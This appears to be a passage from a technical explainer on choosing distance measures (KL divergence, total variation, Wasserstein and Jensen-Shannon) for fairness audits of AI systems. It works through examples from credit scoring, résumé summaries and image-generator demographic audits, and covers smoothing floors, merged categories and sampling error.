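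With scores, an auditor also has to weigh the size of each change against the number of people it affects. Suppose the bank turns its fraud flag into a trust score of 0 for flagged customers and 1 for everyone else. W1 between the groups is 0.009, because 0.9 percent of the probability has to move from one end of the scale to the other. Suppose also that the bank has a credit score from 0 to 1, and that everyone in one group scores 0.01 higher than they would in the other. W1 is then 0.01, so by this measure the credit score is slightly worse than the fraud flag.

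W1 is the same whether 100 people lose 0.01 each or one person loses 1. Many people would object to treating these cases as equal if the one person lost access to their money. W2 gives more weight to longer distances and reverses the ranking, with 0.095 for the trust score and 0.01 for the credit score.

But a small shift can matter a lot if the lender uses a pass mark. Suppose the credit scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the pass mark is near the average. A shift of 0.01 then changes the share of people who pass by about 4 percentage points, or 400 people in 10,000. That is over four times the 90 extra people the bank flags for fraud.

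The bell curve also makes it possible to compare a difference in averages with a difference in spread. In the table, group B's scores follow a bell curve. Group A's scores either average 0.1 standard deviations higher or have the same average and a 10 percent wider spread. KL divergence takes group A as its first argument, and distances on the score scale are in standard deviations of group B.

| | Higher average | Wider spread |
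|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0050 | 0.0097 |
| Total variation | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| W1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Ratio of A to B above 3 standard deviations | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Ratio of A to B above 4 standard deviations | 1.5 | 4.4 |

W1 is larger for the higher average than for the wider spread. Total variation is slightly larger for the wider spread, and KL divergence is almost twice as large for the wider spread as for the higher average.

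Extreme scores explain much of this. When the spread is wider, only about 0.6 percent of group A's scores are more than three standard deviations from the average, but they account for about a fifth of the KL divergence (using the adjusted terms, which are never negative), 4 percent of the total variation and less than 2 percent of W1. A company that hires only people who score above three standard deviations, about one in 740 of group B, would learn almost nothing relevant from W1.

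The KL divergence alone wouldn't reveal much either. A value of 0.0097 nats looks negligible, and few readers would guess from it that one group is 2.4 times as likely to be hired. The hiring rates would show this directly.

### How far the measures can disagree

A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation. This is Pinsker's inequality, which applies whichever group comes first:

TV ≤ √( KL / 2 )

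A KL divergence of 0.005 means that the groups' probabilities can't differ by more than 5 percentage points for any event. The overdraft offers almost reach this limit. The fraud flag's KL divergence of 0.0141 would allow a total variation of 0.084, more than nine times the actual value.

Pinsker's inequality is less useful for large divergences. As *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes, it provides no information once KL divergence reaches 2 nats, because total variation can never exceed 1 anyway. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality still works there:

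TV ≤ √( 1 − exp(−KL) )

At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality limits total variation to 0.93. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter limit up to about 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle-Huber does above that. Most differences between demographic groups in the examples so far are well below this point, so auditors will usually want Pinsker's.

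A small total variation in turn guarantees a small W1 if the scale has a limited range, because W1 divided by the length of the scale can't exceed total variation:

W1 ≤ range × TV

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, prove that total variation limits W1 from below as well as above if the scale has separate steps, since any probability that moves must move at least one step. On a five-point rating scale, W1 therefore lies between one and four times the total variation. On a continuous scale, W1 can be close to zero while total variation is 1, as when one group is always offered a salary of $100,000 and the other $100,001.

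On a scale from 0 to 1, a low KL divergence therefore ensures that the other two measures are low as well. But a low total variation doesn't ensure a low KL divergence, and neither does a low W1. Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012), in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of $L_1$ balls*, state that no general limit of this kind is possible. They do cite one that holds under certain conditions:

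KL(P||Q) ≤ 2 · TV · ln( 1 / smallest probability in Q )

This limit gets looser as the rarest outcome in Q gets rarer. If the gap in fraud-flag rates stays at 0.9 percentage points, total variation stays at 0.009 as the lower rate falls, but the KL divergence rises. It is 0.014 when the lower rate is one in 1,000, 0.032 at one in 10,000 and 0.073 at one in a million, and it grows without bound as the lower rate approaches zero.

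The measures can also differ when no outcome in the second distribution is rare. In an example from Gibbs and Su, adapted here to a representation audit, the reference gives ten groups 10 percent of the portraits each. One image generator draws a single group 60 percent of the time and four others 10 percent each. Another draws five groups 20 percent of the time each. Both omit five groups, and both have a total variation of 0.5 from the reference. The first generator has the higher KL divergence, 1.075 compared with 0.693, because its portraits are more concentrated. Total variation doesn't depend on how the excess is divided among the overrepresented groups.

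### When the measures agree in practice

These examples were constructed to produce disagreement. In published comparisons, the measures often give nearly the same ranking.

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, used US census data from California to predict people's incomes, then compared the predictions for nine pairs of racial groups. One measure was how well a classifier could tell the two groups apart from the predictions. The others were the Wasserstein distance and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap at any threshold. (The thesis labels the Kolmogorov-Smirnov figures as p-values, but they behave like the distance itself.)

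| Pair | Classifier score | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Other | 0.709 | 0.338 | 0.256 |
| White and Other | 0.675 | 0.282 | 0.209 |
| Other and Black | 0.628 | 0.216 | 0.143 |
| Asian and Mixed | 0.607 | 0.159 | 0.128 |
| Other and Mixed | 0.593 | 0.169 | 0.117 |
| Asian and Black | 0.587 | 0.142 | 0.111 |
| White and Black | 0.570 | 0.113 | 0.080 |
| White and Mixed | 0.546 | 0.082 | 0.058 |
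| Black and Mixed | 0.523 | 0.055 | 0.023 |

The classifier and the Wasserstein distance rank all nine pairs in the same order, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance only swaps two pairs that are next to each other in that ranking. This agreement is encouraging, but the largest Wasserstein distance in the table is 11 times the smallest, and most reasonable measures will rank differences alike when they vary that much in size. Mougan Navarro didn't report KL divergence or total variation, so we can't tell from the table whether those two would agree as well.

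*DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used total variation to compare colours rather than demographic groups. It measured how the colours of objects such as cars changed when faster image generators replaced slower ones. It ranked 14 replacements by total variation, after correcting for sampling noise, and compared this ranking with those from other measures. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.987 with Jensen-Shannon divergence and 0.974 with Hellinger distance. KL divergence might have agreed less closely because, unlike those two measures, it can grow without limit when an outcome is rare.

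*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) made a more direct comparison and found a clear conflict. It calculated KL divergence, total variation and W2 for predictions based on German credit data. The comparison was between models that disagreed about how much being male improves an applicant's credit risk, not between men and women. Each model predicted the risk of 300 applicants as if all were men. Álvarez compared a baseline model with one that gave less weight to being male and with one that gave more.

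| Distance from the baseline model | Less weight | More weight |
|---|---|---|
| W2 | 0.079 | 0.067 |
| KL divergence | 1.098 | 5.349 |
| Total variation | 0.653 | 0.653 |

The model with less weight is further from the baseline by W2, but the model with more weight is almost five times as far away as the other by KL divergence. The two are equally far by total variation. Álvarez estimated KL divergence by smoothing the 300 predictions into a curve, which may account for part of the difference in KL divergence between the models. The estimate can depend heavily on how the smoothing fills regions where one model has almost no predictions.

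Álvarez also applied a cut-off of 0.1 to every measure. KL divergence and total variation exceeded it in both of these comparisons, while W2 did not. The measures have different scales and, as Álvarez acknowledges, may need different cut-offs, so this disagreement is less informative than the conflicting rankings, which don't depend on a cut-off.

Álvarez recommends reporting all three distances with confidence intervals. This is sensible because a disagreement among them can alert readers to a difference in the extremes or in the size of the changes. But the auditor still has to decide which difference to act on.

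### Differences that all three measures miss

All three measures can also show no difference between groups even when a person's name affects the result. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write 982,656 summaries of invented résumés. Each résumé appeared in eight versions that differed only in the name, which suggested a man or a woman who was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Each summary had three factual sentences about the applicant's experience, then one assessing how well the applicant suited the job.

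The names made almost no difference on average, but some groups had large changes more often than expected. The groups' average summaries differed by less than one word in length and by at most about 0.01 in sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1. To define a large change, Nghiem and colleagues first measured how much each model's assessment changed when they ran the same résumé twice with the same name. They counted a change as large if it exceeded 95 percent of the changes between these reruns. With the three open models, some groups of names had large changes 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as expected from the reruns. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate was close to that expected from the reruns.

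In one case, Llama assessed the same applicant for a job as chief executive under two names. With an Asian woman's name, the summary mentioned "the ability to direct staff". With a Black man's name, it listed staff management and fiscal accountability as things the applicant had done. A classifier that measures how active and decisive a person sounds scored the first summary 0.08 out of 1 and the second 0.90. But the large differences in score didn't consistently favour any group.

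Nghiem and colleagues then asked two models to rate applicants from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini saw only Gemma's assessment sentence, the groups' ratings did not differ significantly, but for 14.0 percent of the résumés, the highest and lowest ratings across the eight names were at least two points apart. When GPT-4o-mini rated the original résumés, the groups' ratings differed slightly but significantly, and only 5.4 percent of the résumés had a gap that large. With the full summary, 5.9 percent did, so the factual sentences removed most of the extra variation across names.

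Nghiem and colleagues didn't calculate KL divergence, total variation or W1, but all three can miss this problem. Suppose one résumé is rated 8 with a White name and 4 with a Black name, while another is rated 4 with a White name and 8 with a Black name. Half of the ratings in each group are 4 and half are 8, so the two distributions are identical and all three measures are zero, even though changing the name changes each résumé's rating by four points.

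The distances don't reflect this because they depend only on each group's distribution of ratings, not on which résumé received which rating. For W1, the optimal plan matches the 8 that one résumé gets with a White name to the 8 that the other gets with a Black name, so nothing has to move. If the auditor instead compares each résumé's two ratings, they differ by four points on average. This average is never less than W1, because matching every résumé with itself is one of the possible transport plans.

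An auditor can detect such changes by running each résumé many times with each name, calculating a distance for each résumé, and averaging the results. In the example, the total variation for each résumé would be 1. The repeated runs are necessary because some of the variation is unrelated to names. Nghiem and colleagues found that among cases with a large change between names, 72 to 88 percent also had a large change when the name stayed the same. They suggest such reruns as an easy first check, which would flag roughly three-quarters of the high-risk cases without any information about the applicant's group.

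## Outcomes that one group never receives

Suppose an AI tool refers 2 percent of the patients in group A to a specialist and never refers anyone in group B. With group A first, the KL divergence includes the term 0.02 · ln(0.02/0), which makes the whole sum infinite. It would still be infinite if the tool referred only one in a million of group A's patients. With group B first, the formula multiplies the referral term by group B's rate, which is zero, so only the patients without a referral count:

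KL(B||A) = 1 · ln(1/0.98) = 0.020

Suppose one group never receives certain outcomes, and these make up a share m of the outcomes the other group receives. The KL divergence with the excluded group's distribution as the first argument is then at least −ln(1 − m), a bound only slightly larger than m when m is small.

The infinite value means that a single referral proves the patient is from group A. But an observer may wait a long time for one. The chance of seeing no referrals is still 49 percent after 35 decisions about group A's patients, and it takes 149 decisions to fall below 5 percent.

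To detect exclusion, an auditor should therefore use as the first argument of the KL divergence the group, or the reference distribution, whose outcomes might be missing from the other. It is then difficult to decide how to handle an infinite result.

### Missing groups in eight image generators

Wei and colleagues compared eight image models, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones, with the world population. They used the population as the first distribution in the KL divergence, so the divergence should be infinite whenever a model leaves out a group. The table gives the results for the prompt that specified no emotion, using five age groups and four racial categories.

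| Model | Age: KL | Age: Jensen-Shannon | Age: total variation | Race: KL | Race: Jensen-Shannon | Race: total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Proteus | 8.61 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 9.45 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| SANA | 13.69 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 5.07 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Hunyuan | 8.02 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 1.79 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
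| Qwen | 5.58 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Kolors | 1.09 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 1.96 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Wan2.1 | 5.59 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

SANA is by far the worst model for age by KL divergence, at more than 12 times Kolors's figure, but it is slightly better than Kolors by total variation.

SANA drew nobody aged 40 or over, and its reported total variation of 0.54 implies that it drew no children under 10 either. If it drew only teenagers and adults under 40, and drew both groups more often than their world shares, the total variation would equal the missing groups' share of the world population, which is about 54 percent.

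SANA's KL divergence should then be infinite. A finite figure means the calculation replaced zero with a small probability, called a smoothing floor. Wei and colleagues don't state the floor, but their results imply that it was about 10⁻¹². A missing group with world share w adds w · ln(w/floor) to the total, so SANA's figure depends heavily on the floor, while Kolors's doesn't depend on it at all.

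| Floor | SANA, age | Kolors, age |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² (inferred) | 13.7 | 1.09 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10.0 | 1.09 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.2 | 1.09 |
| 10⁻³ | 2.5 | 1.09 |

The last row is also roughly what SANA would have scored if it had generated one face in each of the three missing age groups. Those three faces out of 1,000 would have lowered its KL divergence of 13.7 nats by 11 nats, but changed its total variation by only 0.003.

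Hunyuan's race result supports the inferred floor. Its KL divergence is 1.79, with a 95 percent interval from 1.55 to 5.31. Wei and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 1,000 faces at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, and recalculating the figure each time. Hunyuan drew one Black face. The chance that a resample omits it is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37 percent. The share of Black faces then drops from 0.001 to the floor. Since Black people make up 16.9 percent of the reference, the KL divergence rises by:

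0.169 · ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) = 3.50

That gives 5.29, very close to the reported upper limit. A floor of 10⁻⁶ would give only 2.96. The interval is also misleading, because the resamples form one cluster below about 2 and another above 5, with almost none in between. For total variation, the interval is 0.62 to 0.65.

So whether Hunyuan's figure is 1.79 or about 5.3 depends on the race a classifier assigned to one face. In a test on generated images, the classifier chose the right one of four racial categories 88 percent of the time, so an auditor should at least look at the picture.

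SANA's high KL divergence reflects a real difference from Kolors that total variation does not show. Kolors also drew far too many young adults, but it drew some people from every age group, including at least nine aged 60 or over. SANA left out three of the five age groups, so someone who asks it for portraits may never see an older person. However, the size of the gap in KL divergence between the two models comes mostly from the floor. It would be more useful to report that in 1,000 portraits, SANA drew nobody from age groups that make up 54 percent of the world population.

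### When the order changes

Each model also generated 1,000 faces for each of six emotions. Wei and colleagues compared these with the model's faces without an emotion, using the emotion faces as the first distribution in the KL divergence. The divergence is therefore infinite when an emotion adds a kind of face that was absent before, but not when it only removes one.

Across all eight models, the share of men rose from 58 percent when no emotion was specified to 95 percent for angry faces, and four models drew fewer than ten women among 1,000 angry faces. If a model that normally drew equal numbers of men and women drew only men for angry faces, the KL divergence for gender would be just 0.69 with the angry-face distribution as the first argument.

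A few faces in combinations that a model had not drawn before can raise KL divergence more than a larger overall change does. Wei and colleagues compared combinations of gender, race and age, and found a KL divergence of 0.89 for SANA with sad prompts and 0.63 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 with happy prompts. Jensen-Shannon divergence reversed the order, at 0.07 for SANA and 0.23 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. If the floor was again 10⁻¹², SANA could reach its KL figure with only about 3 percent of its sad faces in new combinations. Wei and colleagues warn that nearly empty combinations can inflate KL divergence, and they recommend Jensen-Shannon divergence for comparing models and emotions.

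Prompts in different languages show the same asymmetry. When asked for a portrait of a person, Kolors drew a woman 46.2 percent of the time in response to English prompts and 0.3 percent of the time in response to Chinese ones. KL divergence is 2.00 with the English results first and 0.60 with the Chinese results first. If the Chinese share had been exactly zero, the first figure would have been infinite and the second would have risen only to 0.62.

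### Choosing a smoothing floor

The choice of floor can also change which of two problems looks worse. Suppose the tool in the referral example also approves a treatment for 50 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B. With group A first, the KL divergence for approvals is 0.223. For referrals, it is 0.455 with a floor of 10⁻¹² but 0.178 with a floor of 10⁻⁶. An auditor who ranks the two problems by KL divergence would therefore investigate referrals first with the smaller floor and approvals first with the larger one, even though the tool's decisions are the same.

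Using a floor of 10⁻¹² means assuming that the model draws a missing group about once in a trillion images. A sample of 1,000 images can't support that assumption, because a group that the model draws once in 10,000 images will be missing from 90 percent of samples that size.

A more defensible method is to add a small number, such as one half or one, to the count of every outcome before calculating the shares, so that the floor falls as the sample grows. For SANA, adding one half to each age group gives a KL divergence of about 2.9, and adding one gives 2.5. If SANA had drawn 10,000 faces and still omitted the same groups, adding one would give about 3.8. The figure rises because a larger sample with no older faces is stronger evidence that the model excludes them. The choice between one half and one is still arbitrary, but it affects the result much less than the choice between 10⁻⁶ and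 10⁻¹².

The report should state which method the auditor used and which outcomes it affected, so that readers can recalculate the result with a different floor.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence needs no floor because it compares each group with the average of the two, which includes every outcome that either group receives. An outcome with share w in one group and zero in the other adds ½ · w · ln 2 to the divergence, or about a third of w.

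For the referrals, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0070 nats, about 35 times the figure for rates of 49 and 51 percent. The gap is two percentage points in both cases, so the measure does give exclusion extra weight. But the referral figure is only a seventh of the 0.051 nats for the approval rates of 50 and 80 percent. An auditor who replaces KL divergence with Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values but may no longer notice when a small group is shut out.

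This compromise works fairly well in the image audit. SANA's Jensen-Shannon divergence for age is 0.26, higher than Kolors's 0.19, which reflects the missing age groups without letting them determine the whole result.

The choice of logarithm base can still make results hard to compare. Recalculating Wei and colleagues' gender figures shows that their comparison with the world population used natural logarithms. Their comparison of emotions must have used base 2, because it includes a value of 0.90, which is above the maximum for natural logarithms. The same difference between two distributions would therefore produce a value 44 percent larger in the emotion comparison.

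The maximum also depends on the reference distribution. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that score how well a picture matches a caption. For each of 33 healthcare jobs, the researchers took the 100 faces that best matched a caption such as "Photo of a dentist" and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence from equal shares of each group. The age scores were consistently higher than the gender and race scores, so they concluded that age bias was stronger.

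Scores for gender, age and race can't be compared reliably because the maximum score depends on the number of categories. When the reference gives every category an equal share, scores can't reach ln 2, although Siddiqui and colleagues state that they can. The maximum, reached when all 100 faces belong to one category, is 0.216 for two genders, 0.318 for three age groups and 0.478 for seven races. Averaged over the four models, the faces chosen for "nurse" were 96 percent female, which gives a gender score of 0.150. They were 84.5 percent adults aged 20 to 49, which gives an age score of 0.146. The gender score is 70 percent of its maximum, compared with 46 percent for age.

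Equal shares are also an odd reference for age here. They imply that a third of surgeons should be under 20, so a model that matched the real workforce would have a high age bias score.

### Dividing by the maximum

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* divides KL divergence by its maximum so that scores for two genders and four races are on the same scale. This corrects the problem with the maximum in the healthcare study, but it doesn't make missing groups easier to see. A language model that never assigns one of four races to a profession and assigns the other three equally often scores 0.21, and so does a model that assigns one race 61 percent of the time and the other three 13 percent each.

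The method also requires the model to come first in the formula. With the reference first, KL divergence has no maximum unless the auditor adds a floor, which then determines the maximum. In the image audit, a floor of 10⁻¹² would give SANA an age score of about 0.6 and Kolors about 0.05. Raising the floor to 10⁻⁶ would leave SANA's score at about 0.6 but double Kolors's to about 0.11.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* also includes a case where KL divergence is undefined rather than infinite. Models had to label professions by gender, race or education, with the label sometimes before the profession and sometimes after it. When the label was supposed to come first, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, always put it second. All of its answers were rejected, which left no distribution to compare, so the paper reports the score as not available.

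That was better than smoothing the data, because adding one to every count when there are no valid answers produces equal shares, and so a KL divergence of zero from an equal reference. A model that gave no usable answers would have looked fair. But these answers were readable, and an auditor could have reversed the order. When Gemma put the label second as instructed, its gender score was 0.115, the lowest of any model and format in the comparison.

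The study also discarded answers such as "None" and "Unknown". "Unknown" may be the most sensible answer when nothing is known about the person, but a model that gave it for 90 percent of professions would be scored only on the other 10 percent. As with refusals, an auditor can count such answers as an outcome, or at least report how often they occur.

### Fitting bell curves

When outputs are scores, an auditor can fit a smooth curve to each group's scores and calculate KL divergence from the curves. If the auditor fits bell curves, the result is always finite because a bell curve gives some probability to every range of scores.

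Fitting a curve to each group's scores can assign probability to scores that a group never receives. Suppose group A's credit scores follow a bell curve with an average of 600 and a standard deviation of 50. Group B's scores follow the same curve up to 700, but the system never gives anyone in group B a higher score. About 2.3 percent of group A score above 700, so the KL divergence with group A first is infinite. If the auditor fits a bell curve to each group, the divergence falls to 0.0055. The fitted curve for group B implies that 1.5 percent of the group score above 700, although nobody does.

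Liu (2024), in *Robust Evaluation Measures for Evaluating Social Biases in Masked Language Models*, fitted bell curves to the scores that three language models gave to pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair expressed a stereotype and the other reversed it, and a higher score meant the model assigned the sentence a higher likelihood. In five of six checks on the scores for stereotyped sentences, a standard test found no significant departure from a bell curve at the 5 percent level. This is weak evidence about the extremes, where there are few scores.

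Liu argues that the method is more reliable with small datasets, and tested it on random samples of 30 to 80 percent of 1,508 sentence pairs. The new measures always ranked the three models in the same order as on the full set, while two older measures sometimes didn't. However, one of the older measures gave two models nearly equal scores on the full set, 52.9 and 53.3, so a small change was enough to reverse their order.

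A stable ranking may not rank models by bias. One of Liu's measures takes the KL divergence in each direction, divides the larger by the sum of the two, and multiplies by 100, so that 50 means unbiased. But for two bell curves with the same spread, KL divergence is equal in both directions, however far apart the averages are. If a model's scores for stereotyped sentences averaged four standard deviations above those for the reversed ones, the KL divergence would be 8 nats each way and the measure would still be 50. Liu's second measure, based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, would detect this shift.

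### Merging categories

The simplest way to remove a zero is to merge the missing outcome with one that both groups receive. Suppose 2 percent of group A's patients get a specialist and 8 percent get a follow-up appointment, while the rates in group B are 0 and 10 percent. If the auditor merges the two outcomes into "further care", both groups have a rate of 10 percent. KL divergence falls from infinity to zero, and total variation falls from 0.02 to zero.

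Merging categories cannot raise KL divergence or total variation. By the chain rule, the KL divergence for the detailed categories equals the divergence for the merged categories plus the average divergence within them, which can't be negative. For total variation, merging adds up the gaps between the groups' rates, so gaps in opposite directions offset each other and gaps in the same direction keep their full size.

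Wei and colleagues merged the age groups for part of their analysis, counting everyone under 40 as young. With five age groups, total variation was 0.54 for SANA and 0.56 for Kolors. With three, it was 0.37 for SANA and 0.30 for Kolors, which reversed their order. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it fell from 0.67 to 0.35 because the model drew too many young adults and too few children and teenagers, and these errors offset each other when the groups are merged.

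Averaging over prompts or models has the same effect. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Llama 3.1 8B labelled professions as male 54 percent of the time overall when the label came second. That share would score about 0.005 on the study's scale from 0 to 1. But the study scored each of 41 professions separately and then averaged the scores, which gave 0.761. The model strongly associated most professions with one gender or the other, and these associations nearly cancelled out in the overall share.

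Averaging across models weakens one of Wei and colleagues' arguments that Western and Chinese models have similar biases. They averaged the four models in each region and found a Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.006 between the two averages for gender. Pairs of models from the same region differed much more, by 0.30 on average among the Western models and 0.13 among the Chinese ones. For example, SANA drew 95 percent women and Proteus 3 percent, so their biases largely cancel in the Western average. The regional averages could therefore be close even if the individual models followed very different patterns. The average total variation for race is better evidence because they calculated each model's distance before averaging. It is about 0.50 in both regions, but with only four models in each, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

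Some merging of categories is unavoidable. After combining Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to judge the race of generated faces. The raters identified Asian, Black and White faces 89 to 97 percent of the time, but labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern. Separate figures for those groups would have been mostly guesswork. The case for merging is much weaker when the categories are easy to distinguish and the only problem is that one is empty.

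Widening score bins merges outcomes in the same way, but only if each new bin combines whole old bins. Suppose everyone in one group scores 45 and everyone in another scores 55. Bins of 20 points put both groups between 40 and 60, so KL divergence and total variation are zero. Bins of 50 points separate the groups, so KL divergence is infinite and total variation is 1. An auditor can therefore make a difference appear or disappear by moving the boundaries. The Wasserstein distance between the original scores is 10 points, but if the auditor replaces each score with the midpoint of its bin, it becomes 0 with the narrower bins and 50 with the wider ones.

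## Small groups and sampling error

Suppose a company's AI tool rates employees from 1 to 5 and treats men and women identically. An auditor who samples 50 women and 1,000 men will still find slightly different shares of each rating by chance. A gap in either direction raises KL divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distance, so these chance gaps don't cancel out. A plug-in estimate, which treats observed shares as true probabilities, is therefore almost always above zero and tends to be highest for the smallest groups.

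### Distances between identical groups

The average error in KL divergence follows from the approximation for close distributions, half the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x). Suppose both groups truly receive an outcome with probability p, and the auditor has n outputs for one group and m for the other. The squared gap between the observed shares is then p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m) on average. Dividing by p leaves (1 − p)(1/n + 1/m). Over k outcomes, the values of 1 − p add up to k − 1, so for two identical distributions:

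average plug-in KL ≈ (k − 1)/2 · (1/n + 1/m)

The table applies this to a tool that gives each of the five ratings to 20 percent of each group, so the true distance is zero in every row. The total variation and W1 figures assume that the noise follows a bell curve, in which case the average absolute gap is about 0.8 standard deviations.

| Women | Men | KL divergence | Total variation | W1, in rating points |
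|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.042 | 0.116 | 0.21 |

Sampling error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 50 women, increasing the number of men from 1,000 to a million would lower the average KL divergence only from 0.042 to 0.040.

These errors are as large as some serious disparities. In the earlier example, where half the women who should have got a 5 get a 4 instead, the total variation is 0.1. Samples of 50 women whom the tool treats exactly like men have a higher total variation than that on average. An auditor who ranks several ethnic groups by their raw distance from the majority may therefore just be ranking them by sample size, with the smallest group at the top.

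Even a large audit may include few of the cases that a metric depends on. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* argues that sample size alone can bias common fairness metrics. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) tests models that predict people's occupations. With 10,000 observations, the test set contained only 41 predicted surgeons. The gender gap in how often the models recognised real surgeons usually had the same sign, but it reversed in some of the small samples. Part of this variation came from the models, because each sample was also used to train a new model.

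### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that each outcome appears several times in each sample, and a common rule of thumb is an expected count of at least five. If 2 percent of patients get a referral, a sample of 50 patients has a 36 percent chance of containing no referrals. KL divergence is then infinite if the small group comes second in the formula and the other group has any referrals, even when the system treats both groups alike.

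When a group is small, the order that detects exclusion can't distinguish it from sampling error. A single face similarly widened Wei and colleagues' interval for one image generator.

The formula's result is far too high when there are many more outcomes than outputs. Suppose an auditor compares 50 outputs with a reference in which 1,000 outcomes have equal shares. The reference has no sampling error, so 1/m drops out and the formula gives about 10 nats. But the KL divergence can't exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. It would usually be about ln(1,000/50), or 3.0 nats, because nearly all 50 outputs would be different.

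The outputs also have to be independent. If an auditor collects 1,000 replies for each group from 20 prompts, and the prompts differ between the groups, the distance will reflect differences between the prompts too. The noise can then be much larger than the formula predicts.

### Testing for a real difference

A chi-square test can check whether chance could explain a measured KL divergence. If the groups are identical and the samples are large enough, 2 · KL / (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean k − 1, which gives the bias formula again.

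With five possible ratings, 50 women and 1,000 men, the measured KL divergence is below about 0.10 in 95 percent of samples if the two groups do not differ. A result of 0.08 is therefore weak evidence of a difference, although it is nearly twice the average for identical groups. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 percent limit is 0.0095, and 0.08 would be overwhelming evidence of a difference.

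A related test, the G-test, compares each group with the pooled data, so it never gives an infinite result. When both groups have n members, the test statistic is 4n times the Jensen-Shannon divergence in nats. That divergence is 0.139 for the college that accepts 20 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B. With the same shares, the statistic is 11.1 for 20 applicants in each group and 5.5 for 10, so only the larger sample exceeds the 5 percent limit of 5.99 for three outcomes.

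Ten applicants per group is too few to trust the chi-square approximation, so a permutation test would be better. The auditor shuffles the group labels across all the outputs, keeping the group sizes fixed, and recalculates the distance. This is repeated several thousand times. If 3 percent of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.03. The method works because every assignment of labels is equally likely when the system treats the groups identically.

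Permutation tests work with any distance and are especially useful for W1. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) points out that the distribution of W1 between two samples from the same population depends on that population. W1 therefore has no universal table of critical values, unlike the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance with continuous scores. The paper also gives conditions under which a permutation test with W1 will detect a real difference with high probability.

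An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5 percent level should expect one false alarm even if the system treats everyone alike. Missed disparities are a bigger concern for small groups. If half the women who should have got a 5 get a 4, a chi-square test with 50 women and 1,000 men will detect the difference only about 40 percent of the time. A company could therefore pass the test because it employs few women.

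### Bootstrap intervals and corrections

Bootstrap intervals like those in Wei and colleagues' audit work badly when the true distance is near zero. The bootstrap treats chance gaps in the original sample as real and adds a second round of noise. For groups of 50 and 1,000 drawn from the same distribution, the resampled KL divergence averages about 0.08, twice the average for the original samples. Resampled distances are almost never exactly zero, so the usual 95 percent interval will nearly always exclude the true value of zero.

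*Inference for Empirical Wasserstein Distances on Finite Spaces* (2016) shows that the ordinary bootstrap also fails for the Wasserstein distance, and that drawing resamples smaller than the original sample fixes the problem. *Limit distribution theory for smooth $p$-Wasserstein distances* (2022) finds that, for a smoothed version of the distance, resampling each group separately fails when the groups are identical, but drawing both resamples from the pooled data works. The pooled method can test whether the groups differ, but it doesn't give a confidence interval for the size of a real difference.

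Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in measures that summarise how much a model's performance varies across many groups. All six measures they examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups, were too high on average. For the variance between groups, they derived the exact error:

average observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

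Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, each group with a true accuracy of 80 percent. The sampling variance is 0.0032, so the observed accuracies have a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points even though the true accuracies are equal. Subtracting the sampling variance corrects the original estimate of the variance between groups. Bootstrap resamples contain the sampling noise twice, so they subtract approximately twice the sampling variance from each resample.

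The table shows how often the 95 percent bootstrap intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations with groups of 50.

| True accuracy | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in every group | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| From 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained an income model on the Adult data, then measured how often it recognised people who earned more than $50,000. Without a correction, the intervals showed clear variation by race and by age. After the double correction, both intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny; the oldest age group made up 0.1 percent of the test data, or about 15 people, and only some of them were high earners. The data were too sparse to tell whether the model treated these groups equally.

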